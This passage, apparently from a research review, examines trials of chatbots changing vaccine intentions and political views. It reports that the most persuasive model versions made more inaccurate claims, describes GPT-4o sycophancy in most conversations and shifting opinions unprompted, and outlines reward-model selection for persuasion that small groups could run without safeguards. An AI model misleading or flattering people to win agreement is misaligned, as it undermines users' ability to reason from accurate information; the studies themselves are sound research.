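In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison with more people. In October 2025 they recruited 7,368 Americans who rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100 and either had an eligible, unvaccinated child or did not yet have children. Participants talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or talked to the model about an unrelated subject. They gave separate ratings for sons and daughters before and after.

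| Comparison | Sons (points out of 100) | Daughters (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine conversation compared with unrelated conversation | +9.7 | +7.7 |
| CDC brochure compared with unrelated conversation | +8.0 | +5.5 |
| Vaccine conversation compared with CDC brochure | +1.7 (not significant) | +2.2 (not significant) |

The margins of error for the last row run from about zero, or slightly below, to about 5 points. In the Sehgal preprint, the default chatbot did 2 points worse than the official materials, with a range from about 7 points worse to 3 points better. Both results are consistent with a chatbot being a point or two better than a good leaflet, or no better, but they rule out the large advantage one might have expected after the conspiracy experiments.

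An earlier version of Xu's preprint was more favourable to the chatbot, reporting that a conversation raised parents' intentions to vaccinate sons by 4 points more than the CDC brochure did, and daughters by 3.5 points more. But Sehgal and colleagues observe that parents in that trial had to spend only one minute on the brochure, while they talked to the chatbot for an average of twelve. A parent who only skimmed the brochure would have received more information from the conversation. The chatbot may still have an advantage in practice if people are willing to talk to it for twelve minutes but would never read a brochure for that long.

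Sehgal's team made parents keep the official text open for three minutes, and nearly all of them reported reading it carefully. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), Neil Sehgal concedes that hesitant parents might not spend that long on a CDC page by choice. The trial therefore fairly compares how the two kinds of message affect people who pay attention, but it is poor evidence of which kind would hold their attention.

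Averages may also hide a difference between the chatbot and the brochure. In Xu's trial, the conversation was significantly more likely than the brochure to raise someone's intention by a large amount, such as more than 30 points. If that result holds up, a chatbot might help a minority of people whom a brochure doesn't persuade, perhaps because they have an unusual worry that it doesn't address. However, Xu's team ran this analysis only after seeing the data, and dividing up a result in enough ways will produce some impressive differences by chance.

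Dropouts are another concern. In Xu's trial, 11.9% of people given the vaccine conversation and 14.2% of those given the brochure dropped out, compared with 5.1% of the control group. People annoyed by a vaccine message are probably more likely to leave, and losing them would make both messages look more effective than they are. Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original view, and the results held. Parents in Sehgal's chatbot groups were also less likely to finish than parents in the other groups.

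Inaccurate information doesn't explain why the chatbots did no better than the leaflets. A second AI model with web search checked all 15,559 claims in the conversations in Xu's study and judged 0.4% of them medically inaccurate. In Sehgal's trial, a clinician read 50 of the chatbots' evidence-based responses and found no errors.

### What was left after 45 days

At day 45, parents given the official materials still scored 5.9 points higher than those given no message, a little under half of the original 13.5-point difference. Points are a better guide to how much the effect faded than Cohen's d, which fell more steeply, from 0.53 to 0.17. The published numbers imply that the standard deviation was about 25 points for the first value of d and about 35 for the second, which would account for the steeper fall.

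At day 15, neither chatbot had a clear effect in the preprint, but the conversational one still had a small effect in the published article. This is probably because the published article has a larger sample, which makes small effects easier to detect. The preprint covers only the 930 parents who finished the session, passed the attention checks and gave the same initial for their child each time, while the published article reports on 1,297. The two versions hardly conflict, since the preprint's estimate for the conversational chatbot at day 15 was a gain of 2.4 points, with a margin of error of more than 4 points in either direction.

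The evidence that the leaflet's effect lasted and the chatbots' did not is weaker than news reports of the trial made it sound. At day 45 in the preprint, intentions were 7.4 points higher among parents who had read the leaflet than in the no-message group, a statistically significant difference. They were 3.9 points higher among parents who had used the default chatbot, which was not significant, but neither was the 3.5-point gap between the leaflet and that chatbot. Intentions were clearly higher, by 5.6 points, among parents who had read the leaflet than among those who had used the conversational chatbot.

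Even so, these effects shrank within weeks, whereas belief in conspiracy theories stayed down for two months. This may be partly because a parent's intention to vaccinate depends on more than one belief. Before the trial, parents in Sehgal's study rated the importance of reasons for not vaccinating out of 100. Side effects averaged 70, vaccination being a family decision 67, the child not being sexually active 64, and letting the child decide when older 57. A parent whose main objection has gone may therefore still have others. A chatbot can correct a mistake about side effects, but it has less to offer a parent who would rather wait until the child can choose.

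Parents also encounter other influences in the following weeks. Sehgal's team suggest that unreliable statements about vaccines from the US government in the spring of 2025 may have made views harder to change. Their study design was also stricter, because parents typically gave their first rating about two weeks before the conversation. This gap makes it harder for parents to remember their earlier answer and adjust the new one to please the researchers.

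### Nearly four times as many appointments

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the Chinese trial, which measured what parents did. The trial randomly assigned whole classes, 180 in total, from ten middle schools in Shanghai and in urban and rural Anhui Province. For two weeks, parents of girls in half of the classes could use a chatbot about the HPV vaccine whenever they liked. Parents in the other classes got usual care, meaning any existing local promotion of the vaccine. The analysis covered 2,671 parents whose daughters had neither received nor booked the vaccine.

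The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked. The database covered the vaccine's risks and benefits, the types available, prices, where to get it and how to book. Parents could talk to an "expert" persona, which gave detailed answers with references, or to a warmer "nurse" persona.

After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% in the other group.

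| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Appointment booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Either | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) |

The "almost four times" figure comes from the researchers' ratio of 3.85, which adjusts for differences between the families and has a margin of error from about 2.5 to 6. *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*, a news story from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), where some of the researchers work, described the girls as "three-times more likely" to have a vaccination booked or received. Both figures can be right, because a group that is 3.85 times *as* likely to do something is 2.85 times *more* likely to do it, which rounds to three. The German broadcaster DW also used "three times", and the opening line of its *Can chatting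 to AI increase vaccination rates?* (2025) mentioned only vaccinating, although four fifths of the parents counted in the chatbot group had an appointment but not yet a vaccinated child.

Ratios are a poor way to describe outcomes this rare. The ratio for actual vaccinations would be about 18, because only one girl in the comparison group was vaccinated. The often-repeated figure for rural areas, where parents in the chatbot group were 8.81 times as likely to book or vaccinate, is based on only three families in the comparison group who did either, and its margin of error runs from under 3 to 28. It is clearer to say that for every 100 parents with access to the chatbot, about five more booked or vaccinated than would have otherwise, and about one of those five had a vaccinated daughter by the end of the study.

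### Did the conversations do it?

The chatbot does not seem to have made parents keener on the vaccine. Before the trial, 74% of the chatbot group and 72% of the other group were willing to vaccinate their daughters. Both figures fell slightly, by similar amounts, even though the researchers counted every parent who had booked a vaccination as strongly willing. Changes in confidence in the vaccine did not differ significantly between the groups. Scores on a ten-point knowledge test rose from 6.3 to 7.1 in the chatbot group and hardly at all in the other. The groups differed most in contact with health professionals, with 49% of parents in the chatbot group consulting one about the vaccine during the two weeks, compared with 18% in the other group.

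So the chatbot, or something that came with it, got willing parents to act. Reminders may explain the effect, since coordinators sent the chatbot group a link every four days and sent the comparison group nothing. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this alone may have kept parents thinking about the vaccine.

The trial's figures give some support to that suspicion. The researchers could match 1,051 parents in the chatbot group to a real conversation, and 69 of them (6.6%) booked a vaccination or had their child vaccinated. Of the other 243 parents in the group, 23 (9.5%) did so. If the conversations had caused most of the effect, we would expect a much lower rate among parents who had none. Some of the 243 probably did use the chatbot, under details that didn't match or through another family member, and the gap between 6.6% and 9.5% could be chance. A trial in which the comparison group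 also got a message every four days, with a link to an official web page, would help separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of the regular messages.

Parents who used the chatbot more were about twice as likely to book a vaccination or have their child vaccinated as those who used it less. This is weak evidence that the conversations changed parents' decisions, since a parent who already intends to vaccinate has more to ask about.

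### Five weeks of lessons in Hong Kong

*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, 2025) reports on a smaller trial of 177 Hong Kong adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. The intervention group took an hour-long online lesson each week for five weeks and discussed it with a chatbot called Auricle. The chatbot used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people explore their mixed feelings and find their own reasons to change. The control group got weekly WhatsApp reminders with links to government websites, and took quizzes.

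Changes in vaccine hesitancy, the main outcome, did not differ significantly between parents who used the chatbot programme and those who did not. Readiness to have a vaccine rose significantly more with the programme (from 2.7 to 4.5 out of 10) than without it (from 2.4 to 3.1), with an effect size of d = 0.52. But the difference was no longer significant at three months, and by six months the two groups' scores were almost the same (3.6 and 3.4).

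Trust in the government's vaccine information followed the same course, rising from 41 to 56 out of 100 in the chatbot group, then falling to 47 within three months. It barely changed in the other group. One of the programme's five lessons described the government's efforts against the pandemic, so it directly addressed the source's credibility, which most chatbot experiments don't do. In interviews, people said they had noticed the improvement, but hesitancy didn't clearly fall.

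There are several reasons not to rely heavily on this trial. The two differences that favoured the programme only just reached significance, and the researchers removed what they call the "30% top outliers" before the analysis. Auricle followed a structured dialogue, and one participant complained that it kept returning to the same points, so a current LLM might do better. The sample was also unusual. Nearly four fifths had already had three doses, and counted as hesitant because they had accepted vaccines under pressure from the government, a school or an employer. The worst of the pandemic had passed by the time of the trial, and some participants saw no need for another dose.

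### Why the results differ

| Trial | What the comparison group got | Contact with the chatbot | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Nothing, or three minutes of official text | One conversation of at least three minutes | Stated intention |
| Xu and colleagues | A CDC brochure, or an unrelated conversation | One conversation | Stated intention |
| Hou and colleagues | Usual local promotion | On demand for two weeks, with reminders | Vaccination or appointment |
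| Li | Weekly links to government websites | Five weekly lessons with a chatbot | Vaccine hesitancy |

How effective chatbots look depends largely on what they are compared with. They look effective compared with no intervention or an unrelated conversation, but show no clear advantage over official information that people have actually read. The Chinese trial didn't compare its chatbot with official information, which is the Penn team's main criticism of it in the Penn Engineering article. We therefore don't know how many of the parents in the trial would have made an appointment after a leaflet and a few reminders.

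Length of contact seems a weak explanation for the studies' different results. The Chinese parents had two weeks of access, but the typical parent logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as the three-minute conversations in Sehgal's study. The Hong Kong researchers asked participants for up to five hours and detected no lasting effect. It may matter more that the Chinese parents chose when to talk and what to ask. They asked most often about safety, followed by age and eligibility, and many asked about prices, availability and how to book. In Sehgal's study, the researchers chose when parents talked to the chatbots, whose task was to persuade them.

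Parents' initial willingness to vaccinate is probably a bigger difference between the countries than trust in AI. Most of the Chinese parents already wanted the vaccine, while those in the study by Sehgal and colleagues began at 27 out of 100, and persuading reluctant parents is a different task from prompting willing ones to book. Trust could still matter, since Sehgal and colleagues cite surveys in which trust in AI is more than twice as high in China as in the three countries they studied, and source discounting implies that a trusted chatbot should persuade more. But that should also have made the Chinese parents more willing to vaccinate, and their willingness did not rise.

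Cost and supply limited what that prompting could achieve. The Chinese families had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at about $48 a dose for the domestic version and $183 for the imported one. Most preferred the imported version, which often had a waiting list of six months or more. This helps explain why half of the chatbot group consulted a health professional while only 7% booked or vaccinated. It is also why the researchers counted appointments as well as vaccinations. They checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents' reports of bookings, some of which may not have led to vaccination. The setting has since changed. *Effectiveness of information interventions in reducing HPV vaccine hesitancy* (2026) notes that China announced in September 2025 that its national immunization programme would include the HPV vaccine. A chatbot could have more effect where the vaccine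 is free, or less if schools offer it to every girl and few parents need prompting.

### From intention to vaccination

Parents' intentions to vaccinate rose in Sehgal's trial, but vaccinations did not. In Hou's trial, vaccinations rose without a rise in intentions. Sehgal's trial was too short and too small to show that intentions are useless for predicting vaccination.

Parents were asked about their intentions for the next 12 months. If they followed through exactly, and the extra vaccinations were spread evenly over the year, the leaflet's 5.9-point advantage would produce about six more vaccinated children per 100 after a year, but only 0.7 per 100 after 45 days. In the preprint, the share of parents who reported a vaccination by day 45 was between 1 and 3 percentage points higher in the three message groups than in the no-message group, with margins of error of about 4 points. Those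 margins are too wide to detect an effect of 0.7 points, or the extra 1.2 vaccinations per 100 in the Chinese trial, so the two studies don't contradict each other on actual vaccinations.

Two findings give better reasons to doubt that raising parents' intentions is enough to get more children vaccinated. In Sehgal's trial, neither a chatbot conversation nor a leaflet made parents more likely to click on a link for booking a vaccine at a pharmacy, even though clicking takes seconds. Sehgal and colleagues also cite a review of 88 randomized trials in which giving people information or correcting misinformation had no detectable effect on vaccination rates. Measures that make vaccines easier to get have worked better. The Penn team's next idea is a chatbot that would also book appointments, send reminders and contact the clinic, making it more like the Chinese one.

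Several planned trials should show more clearly whether chatbots increase HPV vaccination. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (2026) describes one that aims to enrol 875 pairs of parents and adolescents, give some of them an animated conversational character around the time of a clinic visit, and count HPV vaccinations over 16 months. So far it has only pilot results from 21 pairs. Another, registered as *Effectiveness of Large Language Model-Based Chatbot Among Female University Stdents* (2025), will compare vaccination rates among people who get a chatbot, scientific videos, both or neither, so it can separate the chatbot's effect from that of the information. Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* reports plans to test a chatbot against a CDC pamphlet, first online and then in Baltimore clinics, where a nurse may be nearby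 to give the vaccine if a parent agrees.

### What the HPV trials reveal about distrust

These trials provide little evidence on whether people resist because of their motives or because they distrust the source. Sehgal's team chose the HPV vaccine partly because it is less politically divisive among Americans than COVID-19 vaccines. It is still somewhat political, but few parents are likely to see a leaflet about it as a message from the party they don't support.

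In the preprint's breakdown by ideology, the default chatbot raised intentions by about 9 points among conservative parents and 10 among liberal ones, compared with no message. The margin of error on the gap between the two groups is about 11 points either way, which is too wide to show that politics made no difference. The trial might have missed an effect twice as large among liberals as among conservatives.

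The results follow more of a pattern when parents are grouped by their trust in the national health agency. The official materials raised intentions by about 16 points among parents with high trust in the agency and 9 points among the rest. The default chatbot, which gave much the same advice without an official label, raised them by about 14 and 9 points. Source discounting predicts gaps in this direction, but neither was statistically significant. Parents with less trust in the agency were still moved by its leaflet, so their distrust was far from complete. Trust in AI made no clear difference.

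The default chatbot seemed to have a larger effect on religious parents (15 points) than on less religious parents (7 points), even though religious parents might have a motive to resist a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus. This difference too could be due to chance after allowing for the number of comparisons.

Persuading parents to vaccinate their children against COVID-19 is harder, especially among Republicans. In Sehgal's study, parents began with an average likelihood of only 9 out of 100 of vaccinating their child against COVID-19 in the next year, compared with 28 for HPV, and neither the chatbots nor the leaflet changed the COVID-19 figure. None of these messages was about COVID-19, so the result doesn't show that these parents can't be persuaded. But whatever they learned about the safety of the HPV vaccine did not make them more willing to accept the COVID-19 vaccine.

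## Chatbots that argue about policies and candidates

Arguments about taxes, immigration or a presidential candidate favor one political side, unlike most advice about the HPV vaccine. If people reject evidence because it helps their opponents, experiments on politics should show this more clearly. Several research teams have run such experiments, one with nearly 77,000 participants.

### Nine minutes on British politics

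*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then talked to one of 19 LLMs instructed to persuade them of it. The 707 issues covered areas such as housing, taxation and national security, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

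Across versions of the experiment, the conversation raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people by about 7 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading its message, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but their studies were smaller and could easily have missed a difference of 3 points.

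A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is fairly durable for a political message, since Coppock's figure was a third to a half after only ten days. The fall in conspiracy beliefs was much more durable and hardly faded over two months. Perhaps this is because people keep hearing arguments from both sides about taxes or immigration, whereas someone who has given up a theory about the moon landings seldom comes across new evidence for it.

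### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what might make future chatbots more persuasive. They compared small models with large ones, gave some models extra training in persuasion, varied the instructions, and told some models about the person they were talking to. They also used an AI model with web search to check the 466,769 factual claims the chatbots made.

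| What changed | Persuasive effect (points out of 100) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | +1.6 | – |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picked the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (open-source models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
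| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 | – |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than what developers did to it after its initial training. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

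The researchers' most effective training method used a reward model, a second LLM trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model rated most likely to do so. This raised the effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Across the study, training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large AI company or its safeguards.

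Personal data helped very little, despite widespread fears that chatbots will tailor arguments to each person. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found that messages GPT-4 had targeted at the reader were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. In the larger study, the models sometimes had the participant's first rating and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender, education and party. None of these methods added more than a point.

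The 0.4 points in the table measure what giving a chatbot information about a person beforehand adds, which is evidently not much. Even without that information, a chatbot can respond to what the person types, so the small effect does not necessarily conflict with the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, where a tailored conversation did far more than a fixed list of facts.

The content of the replies made more difference. Chatbots given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for those told to focus on facts and evidence. Two methods that political campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion,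 and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between versions. An instruction to use more facts probably also makes replies more specific and confident, so the claims themselves may not explain the whole effect. Still, the result agrees with *Just the Facts*, in which conspiracy believers hardly changed their beliefs when the chatbot had to argue without evidence.

### More claims, and more false ones

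Overall, the AI fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive versions were often the least accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the effect reached 15.9 points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

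David Rand, who worked on the study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones. On this view, the errors are a by-product of quantity and do not themselves make the model more persuasive. Some evidence supports this view. Versions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The researchers also told one large model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than when told to use real information. This test was weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Whatever caused the errors, participants did not notice enough of them to cancel out the advantage of hearing more claims.

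A chatbot does not have to be less accurate to be more persuasive. Training open-source models on successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. Among models with the same later training, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive.

### Harris, Trump and elections elsewhere

Most people have thought more about the candidates for president than about a given housing policy. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 2,300 Americans about two months before the 2024 election. The participants rated Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that argued for one of them, and rated both again. They knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

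Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points out of 100 towards Harris, and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Czarnek in Polskie Radio's *AI chatbots found to influence voters more than traditional ads* (2025). However, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) puts the shift among Harris voters at 1.51 points, and Science News has the two groups the other way round. These changes are small, but about four times as large as the effects of video advertisements researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

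The same team found much larger effects elsewhere. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and opposing voters moved by about 10 points. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs also had effects of 10 points or more.

One explanation is that Americans are unusually partisan and resist the other side's arguments more strongly. The Massachusetts participants were also Americans, though, and their result suggests that familiarity with the subject matters too. By September 2024 voters had been hearing about Trump for years, and people with strong prior beliefs should barely react to six more minutes of argument, even if they weigh it fairly. Probably few people had such settled views about psychedelics. But the ballot measure also didn't involve a party's candidate, so the comparison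 can't separate the effects of familiarity and partisanship.

People can rate a candidate more warmly without changing their vote. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the US chatbots changed how people felt about the opposing candidate but not about their own, and few participants changed their voting plans. In Canada and Poland, roughly one in ten said they would now vote differently, according to Rand in The Star's *Studies* (2025). *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizable effects on what people did as well as on their attitudes. In the HPV trial, by contrast, neither chatbots nor leaflets led parents to click a booking link.

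Much of the chatbot's persuasive effect again came from facts. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts, its effect fell by 78% in Poland and by more than half in Canada. In the US, conversations about policy persuaded people more than conversations about the candidates' personalities.

In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to be truthful. An AI model checked the claims, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people found the same difference, which makes it less likely that the model was simply harder on the right. Gordon Pennycook, one of the study's senior researchers, compares the result with earlier findings that right-wing users share more inaccurate information on social media. The models may have learned this imbalance from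 what people write online.

### Chatbots with no instructions to persuade

In the experiments described so far, researchers told the chatbot which side to argue. People who ask ChatGPT about gun control outside a study usually get its default answer. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, studied whether those default answers lean to one political side and whether that lean influences users' views.

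Researchers gave 43 LLMs the same votes and survey questions that members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and 60,000 American voters had answered. On the survey questions, every model scored on the Democratic side of the scale. About half of the models' positions on particular issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The lean was much weaker in replies to questions that real ChatGPT users had asked. A panel of other LLMs judged between 64% and 81% of each model's replies to be neutral.

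An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, covered 31 models and reported that people who discussed an issue with a chatbot were up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference, even when they were only seeking information. The newer version replaces that result with a larger, preregistered experiment in which 1,523 Americans considered proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they either talked to a model for three minutes before choosing "support" or "oppose", or chose right away. Some models were told to argue a side. Others, chosen because they leaned left or right on that topic, were told only to stay on the subject and behave naturally.

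Across all the models, people were 3.5 points more likely to end up on the model's side, but this effect came entirely from the models instructed to argue, which moved people 10.6 points more than the others did. The models that behaved naturally had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, and the data were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter.

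A longer conversation may have a different effect. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in the UK. Some talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, while a control group recorded their own views without talking to the model. In one version GPT-4o had no assigned position, and in two others it was told to maintain one side, though not to persuade.

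| GPT-4o's position | Change compared with the control group (on a scale from 0, "not far enough", to 10, "too far") |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |
| None assigned | −0.37 |

Even with no assigned position, the model moved people toward feminist views about as much as the anti-feminist version moved them the other way. This experiment may have found an effect where Aldahoul and colleagues found none because of its longer conversation, its use of voice, its finer scale or its topic. Feminism may be a subject on which GPT-4o leans strongly. One model and one question are too little to generalize from, but the experiment shows that a chatbot can shift people's views without being instructed to.

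The researchers also examined sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. They defined it broadly, including cases where the chatbot softened its disagreement until it hardly challenged the user, and found it in at least 87% of conversations in every version. Sycophancy had no detectable relationship with how far people's opinions moved. But users felt more in agreement with a sycophantic chatbot and rated it as more persuasive, so people's own reports are a poor measure of whether a chatbot persuaded them.

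### Partisans and a model from the other side

Unlike these experiments, the one in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) was designed mainly to see how partisans respond to a model that leans against their party. The researchers recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave each participant a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased.

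In the first task, participants used the model to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the second, they played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They showed the model their budget, discussed its suggestions and submitted a final version.

Partisans generally moved towards the model's views, even when it favoured the other side. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. On the obscure subjects, partisans moved significantly towards the opposing side's model in three of four comparisons with the neutral model. The exception was Republicans discussing causes that liberals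 favour, apparently because the neutral model also made them more favourable to those causes.

Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect people from being persuaded. Just over half of those who talked to a biased model noticed the bias, and their views shifted about as much as the views of those who didn't. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and people judged the bias only after the conversation, when their own change of mind could have affected the judgment.

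Fisher and colleagues suggest educating people about AI as a defence against biased models. In their study, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved less towards the biased models on conservative subjects. But most of the other comparisons showed no clear difference, and the researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, so something else about those Democrats might explain the result. Aldahoul and colleagues, with five times as many participants, found that neither familiarity with LLMs nor trust in them made a clear difference, although in the conspiracy experiments people with more trust in AI changed their beliefs more.

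### Whether opponents move less

On most measures, people who initially oppose the chatbot's position change their views more than others do. In the UK experiments, people who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. In the US election experiment, chatbots had a larger effect on voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate than on those who already supported that candidate. The feminist version of GPT-4o had its largest effect on people who thought feminism had gone too far.

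This doesn't show that opponents are more open-minded, because supporters have less room to move. If a doubter and someone who is already nearly convinced give an argument the same weight, the doubter moves by more points, as in the earlier vaccine example. An opponent could therefore discount the argument somewhat and still move by more points than a supporter.

The contrary result comes from Aldahoul and colleagues. They had predicted that people would move equally whether or not the model argued against their own party, but people moved 6.1 points less when it did. That gap is large compared with the average effect of 3.5 points. Lack of room on the scale can't easily explain it, since people who already share their party's position have less room to move toward it. Most Americans also know where the parties stand on guns, immigration, policing and taxes, unlike on covenant marriage.

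There are good reasons to be cautious about this gap, though. The researchers' pilot study had pointed in the opposite direction, and the gap was no longer significant after correction when they separately analyzed models with and without instructions to argue. The gap was also about as large, in relative terms, for models without those instructions. That is odd if it reflects resistance to arguments, because those models had no persuasive effect on average. Aldahoul and colleagues want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

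The two parties may also differ because the chatbots argue better for one side. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that, even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT biased against their party. Yet by Czarnek's figures, Trump voters moved further than Harris voters, the opposite of what we would expect if that suspicion determined persuasion. The pro-Harris chatbot's claims were more accurate, which may have helped. Similarly, in the voice experiment, GPT-4o answered the reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it when it argued that feminism had gone too far, compared with 83% when it argued the other side. Someone who saw only the ratings might have attributed the resulting difference to feminists being more stubborn.

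There is some evidence that party loyalty weakens persuasion, but little that it makes people reject the arguments outright. Outright rejection would leave opponents with the views they would have held without the conversation, but in the UK experiments they ended up 15 points away from those views. The shifts of 2 to 4 points in the US election come closest to rejection, but Science News reports that chatbots arguing for a voter's own candidate also had little effect. In the experiments by Fisher and Aldahoul, nobody told participants that the model had a side, which removed one of the main reasons a partisan might have had to distrust it.

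## Does it matter whether people think they are talking to an expert, a layperson or ChatGPT?

Participants in most of these experiments knew they were talking to an AI, so their opinion of AI may have made its arguments more or less persuasive. Researchers can test this by having the same model write to everyone and varying only what they tell people about the writer. If people resist mainly because they distrust the writer, a more trusted label should make the same arguments much more persuasive.

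### One model, three labels

In *Artificial Influence?* (2025), Goel and colleagues recruited 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Some beliefs were typical of Democrats and others of Republicans, such as the belief that immigrants commit more crimes than US citizens. Participants talked to GPT-4o for up to five rounds. The researchers told some that they were talking to ChatGPT, some to an expert on the topic, and some to another survey respondent who disagreed with them.

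Certainty in the false belief fell under all three labels, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate alternative. One first chose the statement that there was widespread voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election, and after the conversation chose the statement that there was none. Some of those who switched would probably have done so without any conversation.

The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) concludes that the content may matter more than the speaker, although people still prefer a human expert.

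Both comparisons are with the fellow respondent, so they don't show that the expert label worked better than the ChatGPT label. Similarly, the HPV leaflet had a significant effect after 45 days and the default chatbot did not, but the leaflet was not significantly better than the chatbot.

Goel's team also tested whether ChatGPT persuades people because it seems knowledgeable and impartial. Participants who saw AI as more objective or knowledgeable did not respond significantly more to the ChatGPT label. Anti-intellectualism, a general distrust of experts, did not clearly weaken the effect of the expert label either. Both results count against source discounting. The first also differs from the conspiracy experiments, where people with more trust in AI changed their beliefs more.

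However, DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that the study measured how neutral people thought AI was and did not randomize it. Other differences between people, such as how firmly they hold their political beliefs, may therefore have hidden a real effect. A stronger test has to change how neutral the chatbot seems, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did with their warnings.

### The exceptions: climate change and COVID-19 vaccines

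Certainty fell for all the Democratic-aligned beliefs and for all the Republican-aligned ones except those about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

Republicans' desire to protect their political identity doesn't easily explain these two exceptions. Both subjects divide the parties, but fraud in the 2020 election is at least as closely tied to Republican identity, and it was not an exception. People who had refused the vaccine, and perhaps argued about it with relatives, might have been reluctant to admit a serious mistake. That explanation works less well for the causes of climate change, where few people have made a comparable decision.

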